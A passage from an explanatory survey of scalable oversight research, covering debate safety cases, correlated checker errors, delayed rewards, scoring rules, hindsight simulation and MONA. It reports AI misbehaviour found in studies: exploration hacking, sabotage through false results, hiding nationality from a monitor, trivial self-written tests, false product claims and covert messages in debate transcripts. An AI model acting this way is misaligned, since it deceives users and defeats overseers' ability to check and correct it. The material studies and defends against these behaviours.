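| Mafia, a party game in which one player has a secret role | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% looks far better than the other results, but it is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses at random wins half of all debates. The figures are also rough, because Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive instead of training them to, and used simple debates without the protections of newer protocols. A real developer could also give the overseer more time, audits or tools. The experiment is a good reason to measure how oversight changes with the gap, but its figures can't be used as failure rates for a real system.

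### What must hold besides a good game

Even a game that rewards honesty leaves a developer with much to prove. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what remains in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written at UK AISI. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer has to defend four claims:

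1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well, so that it is close to an equilibrium.
2. Near that equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small while the model is in use.
4. The model can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The first claim could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, a critic might never use a strong objection, to keep people from learning about it. This can look the same as a model having no better strategy left to find. In the DeepMind experiment, the prover and critic seemed to stop improving against each other after about 40% of training. They may have been near an equilibrium, but there could still have been better strategies that neither had tried.

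One possible test is to freeze the prover and keep training the critic. If the prover's reward barely falls against this better-trained opponent, that is some evidence the prover had not been holding back. Buhl and colleagues suggest several other tests, including ones that examine a model's internal workings, but say nobody yet knows how to get reliable guarantees, which they call a major gap in their argument.

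For the third claim, the developer keeps debating the model's answers and actions during use and keeps retraining on the results. This costs computing for as long as the model runs. It also works only in low-stakes settings, and Christiano's limit on the total loss there assumed a perfect training objective. Buhl and colleagues suggest adding a term for the errors that remain:

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, *k* is the delay before retraining, T is the number of decisions, and ε′ is the share of wrong answers near equilibrium. If a decision can cost at most $1 and 1% of answers are wrong, the second term adds up to one cent per decision. Unlike the first term, this doesn't shrink per decision as the system keeps running.

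The fourth claim depends on limiting what the agent can do. In the sketch, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends back a research paper. Another copy of the model, trained to check papers, debates the agent about the paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. The developer then resets the data centre. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% are bad, about ten are bad. For the claim to hold, sabotage must require many more than ten bad actions, even if the agent chooses its errors to do as much harm as possible. A paper that misleads without stating anything false could still get through, and so could a plan spread over many runs if the resets fail.

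Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques can't support a strong argument of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that research on alignment safety cases has moved away from practice in other safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case to guide how they reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while many AI safety cases aim to justify a system that is already built. Continued training partly addresses this objection because it covers the period of use, but the sketch includes little on how a developer should use the case while designing the model.

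The second claim also requires good human judgment, or a good simulation of it, at the end of each debate. Consistent mistakes matter more than random ones, which average out over training. The DeepMind judge consistently favored long critiques, and the critic quickly found this bias. Buhl and colleagues suggest looking for such biases by comparing people's verdicts with known answers in subjects like mathematics, but acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other subjects.

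Developers most need a judge in those other subjects. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give the example of a coding agent, which should write code that is easy to maintain and passes tests. Maintainability has no answer key. Kenton and colleagues warn that in such cases a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that merely sounds plausible.

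## What if the checkers are wrong or disagree?

In every scheme described so far, a person or a model gives the final verdict, and the prover's reward depends on that verdict even when it is wrong. Adding more checkers fixes only some of these mistakes.

Suppose a checker is right about 80% of claims. If three such checkers err independently, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are, which happens with probability

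0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

If each checker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three checkers is right 89.6% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 98% of the time. But if the checkers always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many there are. A larger panel reduces random errors, such as misreading a number, but not shared errors, where the checkers all find the same bad argument convincing.

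Human judges' biases are highly correlated from one judge to another and over time, according to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems. More effort doesn't always help. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer hard two-choice questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants saw an answer from GPT-4, an older model, and then researched the question online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but this gave no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

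UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* suggests testing whether it helps to give more weight to confident judges, pool several judges' answers, or let judges talk first. Weighting by confidence works only if people are less confident when they are wrong, but in this experiment research raised their confidence in wrong answers too.

### AI checkers with the same blind spots

AI checkers are cheap enough to use in large panels, but they often fail together. A standard formula converts a panel of *n* checkers, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

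n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This number stays below 1/ρ however large the panel is. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72% of the time, no more often than the best single judge. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had erred independently. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. The sentences came from a collection known for dividing human readers, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some answers counted as errors may be defensible readings.

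Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that more accurate judges can share more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies barely helped. Adding weaker open models made the panel's errors more independent, but lowered the accuracy of its majority vote on this test from 93.3% to 91.5%.

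Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe what happens when a company replaces human checkers with AI. In their model, the cost of checking a task is whichever is lower:

min{human cost, ξ/K},

where K is the amount of computing power available and ξ is a constant. As computing power grows, more tasks become cheap enough to check, so oversight seems to keep up. But if the checker and the AI doing the work fail in the same ways, the rate at which the system drifts from what people want rises from η to

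η × κ,

with κ much larger than 1. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate κ. For a rough idea of its effect, suppose a prover makes false claims 8% of the time and a checker misses 8% of those. Only 0.64% of all claims are then both false and accepted. If shared blind spots make this 7.7 times as common, as for the three strong judges, the figure is 4.9%, and the checker misses most of the prover's false claims.

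Models may also be biased towards their own work. Zhang and colleagues cite Zheng and others (2023), who found that AI judges agree well with people overall but tend to favour their own answers. A developer who uses one copy of a model to check another should expect the same bias.

Repeated checks have a similar limit. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each false claim its own probability of passing a check. Suppose nine out of ten false claims each have a 20% chance of passing any given check, and the tenth always passes. One check lets through 28% of false claims. Five checks let through 10%, compared with 0.2% if the checks were independent, and a hundred checks would do no better. A developer can discover this problem only by testing the checker on the prover's errors, because a checker that reliably catches other mistakes may still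 miss the ones this prover tends to make.

Training can hide how much a checker misses. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that training against an unchanging checker removes the errors the checker can see and leaves the rest. If 10% of a prover's claims are false and the checker catches four-fifths of those, the reported error rate would fall from 8% towards zero, while 2% of the claims would still be false. The remaining error rate may be higher than that, because a prover rewarded for getting claims past the checker can also learn to make more of the errors the checker misses, as happened when models exploited their judges during training.

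The most practical remedy is to test the checkers on a small set of claims with trusted answers, so the developer can see which checkers get the same claims wrong. Hossain and colleagues used such a set to choose between a plain majority vote and rules that give less weight to agreement among similar checkers. Their method chose the plain majority vote for all eight collections of factual claims. Kohli found that better ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent checkers.

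### Allowing for mistakes in carrying out a check

If the overseer knows how often people carry out a check wrongly, it can demand enough checks to make up for it. Zhang and colleagues worked out how many. Suppose a false claim passes a properly executed check with probability at most *q*, and a person executes the check properly with probability at least *c*. In the worst case, every botched check passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

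q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The overseer starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check, and rejects the claim if any check fails. If the overseer accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, no matter how the prover adapts its answers.

In the random test for a product of two matrices, *q* is one half. If people do each test properly about 99% of the time, passing five tests brings the score to about 31, above the 20 needed for δ = 5%. The chance of accepting a wrong product is then at most 3.3%, and a correct one passes at least 91% of the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person who spends the same total effort multiplying the matrices in full gets it right 93.8% of the time. This leaves a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product, which misses the target. But the result depends on how tiring they assume the full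 multiplication to be. If it were half as demanding, it would meet the target and accept correct products more often than the five short tests.

Their other example shows how quickly small errors add up. An organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts by drawing one requirement at random, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. If there are 100 requirements and only one is violated, a proper check finds the violation 1% of the time. An organiser who does 99% of checks properly needs 302 passed checks to reach a score of 20. If every slip makes a satisfied requirement look violated, a flawless schedule passes all 302 checks only 5% of the time.

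The theory takes *c* as given and requires it to hold whatever the prover writes. If a prover finds a layout that makes people overlook overlapping sessions, *c* for those checks could fall close to zero, and the guarantee would fail.

### Assuming that people are wrong somewhere

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a weaker assumption. People are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which. The debate then gets an extra rule:

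1. Before the debate, the critic chooses which human answers it would reject. It may reject at most a fraction ε of all questions.
2. Whenever the debate reaches one of those questions, the critic can replace the human answer with any answer it likes.
3. The prover wins only if its argument survives.

If both AIs play perfectly, the prover can win exactly when no set of mistakes that small could overturn its argument. UK AISI wants the protocol to report uncertainty when such a set exists.

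Suppose the question is whether most of 99 papers support a claim, and ε is 5%, so the critic can change up to four verdicts. If people judge that 66 papers support the claim, at least 62 remain and the answer is "yes". If they judge that 52 do, the critic can reduce the number to 48, which is no longer a majority, so a prover arguing for "yes" would lose. A prover arguing for "no" would also lose, since people judged that only 47 papers don't support the claim. The protocol therefore reports uncertainty.

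Human errors use up some of the robustness that lets an overseer catch a lying prover with a few random checks. If a prover has to misreport more than 5% of the answers to change a count, 90 checks expose it about 99% of the time. But if people are already wrong on 3% of the answers, misreporting just over 2% may be enough to change the count, and the overseer needs 228 checks for the same confidence.

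It is harder to decide which questions the fraction ε should cover. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally see, but trained debaters could steer every debate into that 1%. The developer can measure ε on the questions that debates reach, which are easy to record, but must still assume that people answer most of them correctly.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving suggested comparing ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams. Otherwise, a developer could raise ε until the AI stops making progress on useful work and then lower it slightly, an option he admitted "isn't amazing". Wei Dai also pointed out that the questions relevant to any one claim may be a tiny share of all questions. If a debate depends on 100 questions out of a million, an ε of 1% lets the critic change 10,000 answers,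 including all 100 that matter. The critic would then win every debate, and the protocol would report only uncertainty.

Developers must also decide what reward to give when a verdict is uncertain. If they give the average reward, training neither encourages nor discourages the answer. But a prover that would otherwise lose can then get a higher reward by making the verdict uncertain, so training could teach it to obscure the evidence.

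### Settlement by challenge

Where checkers disagree, the overseer also needs a rule for when to stop asking. In *settlement by challenge*, a claim stands unless somebody disputes it within a set time. The challenger puts down a deposit D, and a panel decides. If the challenge succeeds, the challenger gets the deposit back and a prize R, usually from a deposit that the prover made along with the claim. If it fails, the challenger loses D. With a chance *q* of winning, a challenge pays when

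qR > (1 − q)D, or q > D/(R + D).

If the prize equals the deposit, challengers need a better than even chance of winning. If the panel keeps half of the prover's deposit to cover its costs, the prize is only the other half, and challengers need a chance above two in three.

The right deposit depends on the panel. Suppose it rules correctly with probability *a*. Someone who challenges a false claim wins with probability *a*, and someone who challenges a true one wins with probability 1 − a. Only the challenge to the false claim pays if

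(1 − a)/a < D/R < a/(1 − a).

With *a* = 80%, any deposit between a quarter of the prize and four times the prize works. At 60%, the range shrinks to between two-thirds of the prize and one and a half times the prize. If the panel is usually wrong about some kind of claim, no deposit works, because challenging true claims of that kind pays better than challenging false ones.

Challengers also have to find the false claims. If a check costs *k* and a fraction *f* of claims are false, finding a false one costs k/f on average. When 1% of the claims in the 1,000-claim report are false, this comes to $100 with an AI critic at $1 per check and $20,000 with a specialist at $200 per check. The expected winnings have to cover this cost. As with bounties for errors, people stop looking once the prover is mostly honest, so a claim may go unchallenged because nobody has read it.

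Appeals keep the average dispute cheap because larger panels hear only the cases that losers appeal, and each appeal requires a larger deposit. Suppose challengers dispute 20 of the 1,000 claims and one specialist decides each case for $200. A tenth of the losers appeal to a panel of three specialists, and a tenth of those cases go on to a panel of nine. The average total cost is $4,000 + $1,200 + $360 = $5,560, within the overseer's $10,000. Someone who expects to lose before the last panel has no reason to appeal, so that panel's accuracy also affects cases that never reach it. But nine specialists with the same training may all make the same mistake as one, at nine times the price, so an appeal should use a different kind of check, such as repeating the experiment.

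In training, the deposit is a penalty for a failed objection. The critics that learned to attack every solution had little to lose by objecting. With a penalty nine times the prize, a critic would do better to stay silent unless it had at least a 90% chance of winning. Winning still depends on convincing the judge, so that chance can differ from the chance that the critic is right.

### Voters with a stake in the verdict

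The betting site Polymarket settles many of its markets through a process that lets people challenge a result. Disputes go to a system called UMA, where holders of a digital token vote on the outcome. One market took bets on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's minerals deal before April 2025. In late March, token holders voted "yes", although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. About $7 million had changed hands. Journalists reported at the time that one large holder had cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts, and traders accused this holder of voting to win bets. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds.

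The accusation may be false, but the rules gave voters a reason to do what the traders alleged. Suppose a voter stands to win $100,000 if the answer is "yes", and their votes raise the chance of that verdict by 30 percentage points. Voting "yes" is worth $30,000 to them, whether or not it's the right answer. UMA also takes tokens from people who vote against the majority, so an honest voter who expects others to vote "yes" has a reason to join them. Appeals don't fix this problem if the same people decide the final appeal.

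AI checkers can have a stake in the verdict too. If a developer rewards a group of models for their joint results, a checker in that group gets a higher reward when it approves the others' false claims. So a checker's reward should not depend on which side wins.

### Influence through true evidence

A correct verdict can still leave the overseer with a slanted picture. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a prover that has to show a bridge is unsafe but also tries to suggest that poor maintenance is to blame. Suppose the bridge has 40 faults, 30 from bad design and 10 from poor maintenance. The prover can present only the 10 maintenance faults. Each of them is real and the bridge is unsafe, so a critic who looks for false statements finds nothing to challenge.

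Holland and colleagues analysed this kind of influence in doubly-efficient debate, where the prover states a long series of probabilities and the overseer tolerates small errors. A prover with a hidden message can shift every probability slightly up or slightly down. If each shift has size Δ and there are T rounds, the transcript reveals a substantial part of the message once

Δ²T

is around 1. In the version of the protocol with the least sensitive conclusions, shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points hardly affect the prover's chance of winning. At that size, ignoring constant factors, the message takes about six million rounds to get through. That is far longer than any debate between people, though perhaps not longer than a large computation written out step by step.

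One proposal lets the critic challenge the average error over the last W rounds, as well as single errors. Averaging cancels most random error but leaves steady shifts in one direction. The smallest steady shift the critic can prove shrinks in proportion to 1/√W, so a window 100 times as long lets the critic prove shifts a tenth as large. A prover that makes shifts above this size wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest prover with a true claim still wins at least 60%. The drawback is that the overseer has to check the whole window instead of one step.

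The theory measures how much information the transcript carries, not whether anyone's beliefs change. The proposed check also covers only steady shifts in stated probabilities, so it would not catch the selective list of faults. To catch that, the overseer could ask for all 40 faults and choose at random which ones to examine. A critic could also earn a reward for naming important evidence the prover left out, but the overseer would have to judge what counts as important.

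## Can a model learn from verdicts that arrive late?

Suppose a prover makes 1,000 forecasts a month, its developer updates it every month, and the outcome of each forecast is known a year later. By the time the first verdicts arrive, the developer has updated the model twelve times and about 12,000 forecasts still have no verdict. The first verdicts are on forecasts made by a version of the model that nobody uses any more.

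Because of the delay, the developer has to train today's model on answers from an older one, including mistakes that today's model no longer makes. The delay also makes credit hard to assign. If a forecast about a drug comes true, the developer can't tell from the verdict whether the prover read the trials well or got lucky. And for a year, nothing corrects a prover that has started making false claims. The developer can avoid reinforcing falsehoods by withholding all rewards until the verdicts arrive, but people rely on the uncorrected model in the meantime.

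Stale data is probably the easiest of these problems to manage, although the evidence is mixed. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for every algorithm tested as the number of updates from one batch of answers rose from 4 to 16. But *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method whose accuracy stayed at about 46% as the delay grew from 8 to 128 updates. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the damage to one kind of update, which pushes a model further from answers it has almost stopped giving. Each update in these experiments is one small training step. A monthly update may contain thousands of these steps, so the results don't show that a model could learn from answers a year old.

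### What a fixed delay costs

Theorists measure the cost of slow learning by *regret*, which is the total reward that the best fixed strategy would have earned, minus the total that the learner earned. Over *n* rounds it is

R(n) = maxₐ Σ rₜ(a) − Σ rₜ(aₜ),

where rₜ(a) is the reward for strategy *a* in round *t* and aₜ is the learner's choice. If the average regret R(n)/n shrinks to zero, the learner eventually does as well as the best fixed strategy.

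Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed how to turn a learner that needs immediate verdicts into one that can wait. Their method keeps a separate copy of the learner for each verdict that is still outstanding. After making a prediction, a copy sits idle until its verdict arrives, so no copy ever has to learn from a late verdict. A constant delay of τ rounds requires τ + 1 copies. If the regret without delay is at most f(n), the regret with delay is at most

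(τ + 1) × f(n/(τ + 1)).

With a delay of 12 rounds, there are 13 copies, so over 1,300 rounds each copy handles 100. If f(n) is √n, the limit on total regret is 13 × √100 = 130, compared with √1,300, or about 36, without delay. The delay multiplies the limit by √13, or about 3.6, but average regret still approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

This result holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. If the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a different method greatly reduces the effect of the delay, which then adds a fixed amount to the regret instead of multiplying it. For example, if there are five inferior options and each adds 0.1 to the regret per use, a 12-round delay adds at most 6 to the total regret, however long the learner runs.

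Training thirteen separate language models would be expensive, and each would learn from only a thirteenth of the data. The result for adversarial outcomes also requires that delays don't depend on what the learner predicts. A prover that chooses its own claims could break this condition by favouring claims that take a long time to check.

### When the wait keeps growing

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied delays that grow without limit. They wanted a learner to predict the results of computations too large to run from what it had learned on smaller ones. The learner waits longer for the answers to larger computations.

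Their example uses a series of fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and the fourth 1,000 times, and they see how each coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The loss is the squared error, so the best forecaster says 50% every time and loses 0.25 per prediction. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty loses nothing when the coin lands heads and 1 per prediction when it lands tails.

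After four coins, each forecaster has made 1,111 predictions, and the best one has lost about 278. If the fourth coin landed heads, the gambler has lost at most 111, even if the first three coins all landed tails, so the gambler is ahead of the best forecaster by at least 167, or 15% of the most that anyone could have lost. If the fourth coin landed tails, a second gambler who always bets on tails is ahead by at least as much. The same happens after every coin, because the latest coin always accounts for about nine-tenths of all the predictions.

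Average regret therefore can't shrink to zero, even for a forecaster who makes the best possible prediction every time. An overseer who always followed the forecaster with the best record would always be following a gambler. Giving less weight to later predictions would fix this example but would fail if the number of predictions per coin grew much faster.

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an algorithm, EvOp, that avoids counting the same coin a thousand times. To compare two forecasters, it takes one prediction on which they disagree, ignores all others until it learns the outcome, and then takes the next disagreement. The 1,111 predictions therefore provide at most four comparisons. EvOp scores every forecaster against every rival this way and follows the one with the best worst result against any rival.

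EvOp's predictions converge to the best possible ones if one of the forecasters already makes the best possible predictions from the available evidence and the outcome of every prediction eventually becomes known. If all the forecasters are good but imperfect, the theorem guarantees nothing. Convergence can also be extremely slow. In the coin example, 20 comparisons would take at least 10^19 predictions, and Garrabrant and colleagues write that calling their bounds weak "is an understatement". In later work on logical induction, Garrabrant and others used a market of bettors instead.

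If 1,000 forecasts about 2035 all depend on whether one carbon tax becomes law, they amount to roughly one test of the prover's judgment. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes forecasting agents that earn a reward for each of several dates before an event, with every reward based on the same final outcome. This gives training more rewards per question but no more independent outcomes.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

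Even when outcomes are independent, a good forecast can turn out wrong by chance. If a prover rightly gives an event a 70% chance, the event still doesn't happen 30% of the time. The reward should still make it worthwhile for the prover to say 70%.

Let *p* be the probability that the prover states, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A *proper scoring rule* is a reward S(p, y) for which honesty pays best on average. If the prover believes that the probability is *q*, it expects to earn

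q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0),

and this must be highest at p = q. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other *p* earns less.

The Brier reward, −(p − y)², is strictly proper and is 1 less than Azar and Micali's payment for rational proofs. Under either, a prover that states *p* instead of *q* loses (p − q)² on average. The log reward, which is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, is also strictly proper. The slope of its average is (q − p)/(p(1 − p)), so the prover gains by moving *p* toward *q*.

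A rule that sets the reward equal to the probability the prover gave to the actual outcome isn't proper, although it seems fair. The table shows the average rewards when the prover's own estimate of the probability is 70%.

| Stated probability | Simple rule | Brier reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
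| 99% | 0.70 | −0.29 | −1.39 |

Under the simple rule, the more the prover exaggerates, the more reward it gets. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has a similar effect, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

Proper scoring rules need many outcomes to work. If the true probability is 70%, a prover that says 80% loses an average of only 0.01 more per forecast under the Brier reward than one that says 70%. It takes about 84 independent forecasts for the expected gap between their total scores to grow as large as the random variation in that gap. If verdicts take a year to arrive, a developer can't collect that many outcomes quickly unless it asks many unrelated questions at once.

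### Training on the past

A developer can avoid waiting for outcomes by training on events that have already happened and showing the model only what people knew beforehand. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while it was open and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability, and they based its reward on the Brier score, which compares that probability with the actual outcome. A second experiment added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

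On 1,265 later questions, seven forecasts combined had an average squared error of 0.190. The model's error before training was 0.215, and that of OpenAI's o1, a much larger model of the time, was 0.202. Polymarket's prices were more accurate than any of the models, with an error of 0.151. Answering 50% every time would give 0.25.

The experiment also showed that a training algorithm can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. The common algorithm GRPO samples several answers to each question, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the model gives two answers, 70% and 99%. After the division, the answer closer to the outcome always gets +1 and the other gets −1. The 99% answer is closer 70% of the time, so training favours exaggeration. Without the division, the 99% answer's rare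 large losses outweigh its frequent small gains. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it.

Information from after the forecast date can also distort training, for example through a news article with the wrong date. The choice of questions can reveal answers too. If a question asks whether something will happen before December but closes in June, it probably happened. A model that learns to use such clues looks like a good forecaster but does worse on events that haven't happened yet. The researchers removed questions with suspicious articles from their test set. They also trained on each question only once, in date order, because a model that saw the same questions again had in effect learned the answers.

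In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log reward to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 news events. Another AI model, which did not see the forecasts, determined the outcomes from later news. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training cut the average squared error from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without this training. Calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 22 to 10 percentage points.

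The choice of scoring rule matters even among strictly proper ones. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with five such rules. The Brier and log rewards both reduced the average squared error from 0.186 to about 0.165, but the log reward gave the lowest calibration error. A rule that is most sensitive to errors near 50% reduced the squared error only to 0.173. The main comparison used a single training run per rule, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

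The questions in these studies took days or months to settle, and the method would be hard to extend to questions that take ten years. The events must happen after the model's training data ends, or the model can remember the outcomes. To train on ten-year forecasts whose outcomes are already known, a developer would need a capable model that had read nothing from the last ten years.

Training can also use live events with a short wait. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked three small models 500 questions each evening about events due to settle the next day. The system stored each model's searches and forecasts, added the reward a day later, and updated the model. The models' forecasts generally improved over eight days of training, but some of the improvement may come from learning to look up other people's forecasts, because the models could read prediction markets. About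 36% of questions still had no available answer at the scheduled check, so the system discarded them. If bad news takes longer to publish than good news, discarding late answers will teach a model to be too optimistic. The paper leaves longer delays as an open problem.

### Paying by a later estimate

If the outcome is a year away, the developer could reward a forecast by comparing it with a better-informed estimate made next month, such as a market price. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), models learn better from prices in busy prediction markets than from final outcomes, because single outcomes depend so much on chance.

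The outcome of an event with a 70% chance, recorded as 0 or 1, has a variance of 0.21. A market price that is typically off by five percentage points has a variance of only 0.0025. But if the market consistently overestimates such events at 75%, a model trained on prices will learn to predict 75%. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe the choice between prices and outcomes as a trade of "variance for bias".

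This kind of reward changes what honesty means for the prover, because it rewards predicting what the estimator will say. If the overseer who makes next month's estimate underestimates drug side effects, the prover scores highest by underestimating them too. If the overseer reads the prover's report first, the prover can also gain by being persuasive. The developer should therefore hide the report from the estimator and score some of the estimates against the real outcomes once those are known.

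### Judging advice after a simulated outcome

Sometimes an answer looks good at first and bad once its consequences are visible. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot can see that none of the three on offer has it. If the customer rates the conversation immediately, the chatbot gets a higher rating by claiming that one does. As the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose, but its advice became so bad that customers would have been better off buying nothing.

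Under hindsight simulation, another AI model simulates what happens after the customer's decision, such as the new television turning out not to be 8K, and the rater then gives a rating. The simulator doesn't see the chatbot's claims, so a false claim can't make the simulated outcome look better. In training, an AI model also took the place of the customer and the rater.

Two hundred people then tried the finished chatbots. True utility is −1 for buying something unsuitable and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid.

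| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

People who hadn't yet seen the outcome rated the two chatbots about equally, so their ratings gave almost no warning of the false claims.

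The method works well here because the chatbot has the correct information but also an incentive to hide it, while the simulator can work out the consequences from the product's features. Simulating the outcome of a claim that a drug will reduce deaths over ten years would require knowing whether the drug works, which is the original question. The prover would then learn to agree with the simulator. Liang and colleagues say that simple simulations may not be enough for long, complex chains of events.

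### Rewarding foresight

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue for almost the opposite approach. They worry that if rewards depend on later outcomes, a capable AI can learn to take early steps that make later verdicts come out in its favour, in ways no overseer understands. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training reinforces the action at step *i* according to

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

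where γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA uses only

rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what follows. The developer can pay this reward immediately, so a late verdict no longer holds up training.

In one experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, then used the tone to decide. With MONA,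 the model reached about the best score possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its programs did better on tests it had never seen.

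Approval must not depend on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions of a second, unchanging model, the first model learned to signal nationality to the second model instead. A prediction market could cause a similar problem, because traders who spotted the hidden signal would expect a high reward, and the overseer would unknowingly reinforce the trick. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safer for overseers to predict an action's value themselves, even though this rules out brilliant moves that no person would foresee.

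MONA doesn't stop a model from deceiving the overseer in a single step, such as by making a false claim in a report. It protects later verdicts from tampering, but the prover still gets more reward for whatever looks good now, which is the problem that hindsight simulation addresses. Farquhar and colleagues would use other methods, such as scalable oversight, against single-step deception, and they expect MONA combined with such methods to be safer for superhuman models than hindsight. Hindsight seems better for today's shopping chatbots, since a chatbot has little power over whether a television has 8K resolution. The case for MONA is much stronger when an agent could influence the evidence, for instance by choosing which patients enter a drug trial.

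### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities, but they also reward making events more predictable. An honest prover that assigns an event a 50% chance expects a Brier reward of −0.25. If it can secretly raise the chance to 90%, it can honestly report 90% and expect −0.09. Sometimes the forecast alone makes the event more likely, as when a prediction that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money.

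Training on past events doesn't reward a model for influencing the outcomes it predicts, because it can't change them. *Future-as-Label* explicitly restricts its method to outcomes that don't depend on the model. Live training could reward such influence, although the small models in *FutureWorld* could only search the web.

A developer who trains on live forecasts could choose at random, after each forecast is made, whether to publish it or keep it secret until the event, with most being published. If only the secret forecasts earn a reward, the prover can't gain from the public's reaction to what it says. This leaves fewer verdicts to train on. It also works only if the prover can't affect the event in other ways, and an agent that can send emails or trade shares has many ways to do so.

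## How does logical induction price claims before they are settled?

If an overseer wants to reward claims like those in the October manuscripts before anyone has finished checking them, they need a probability for each one.

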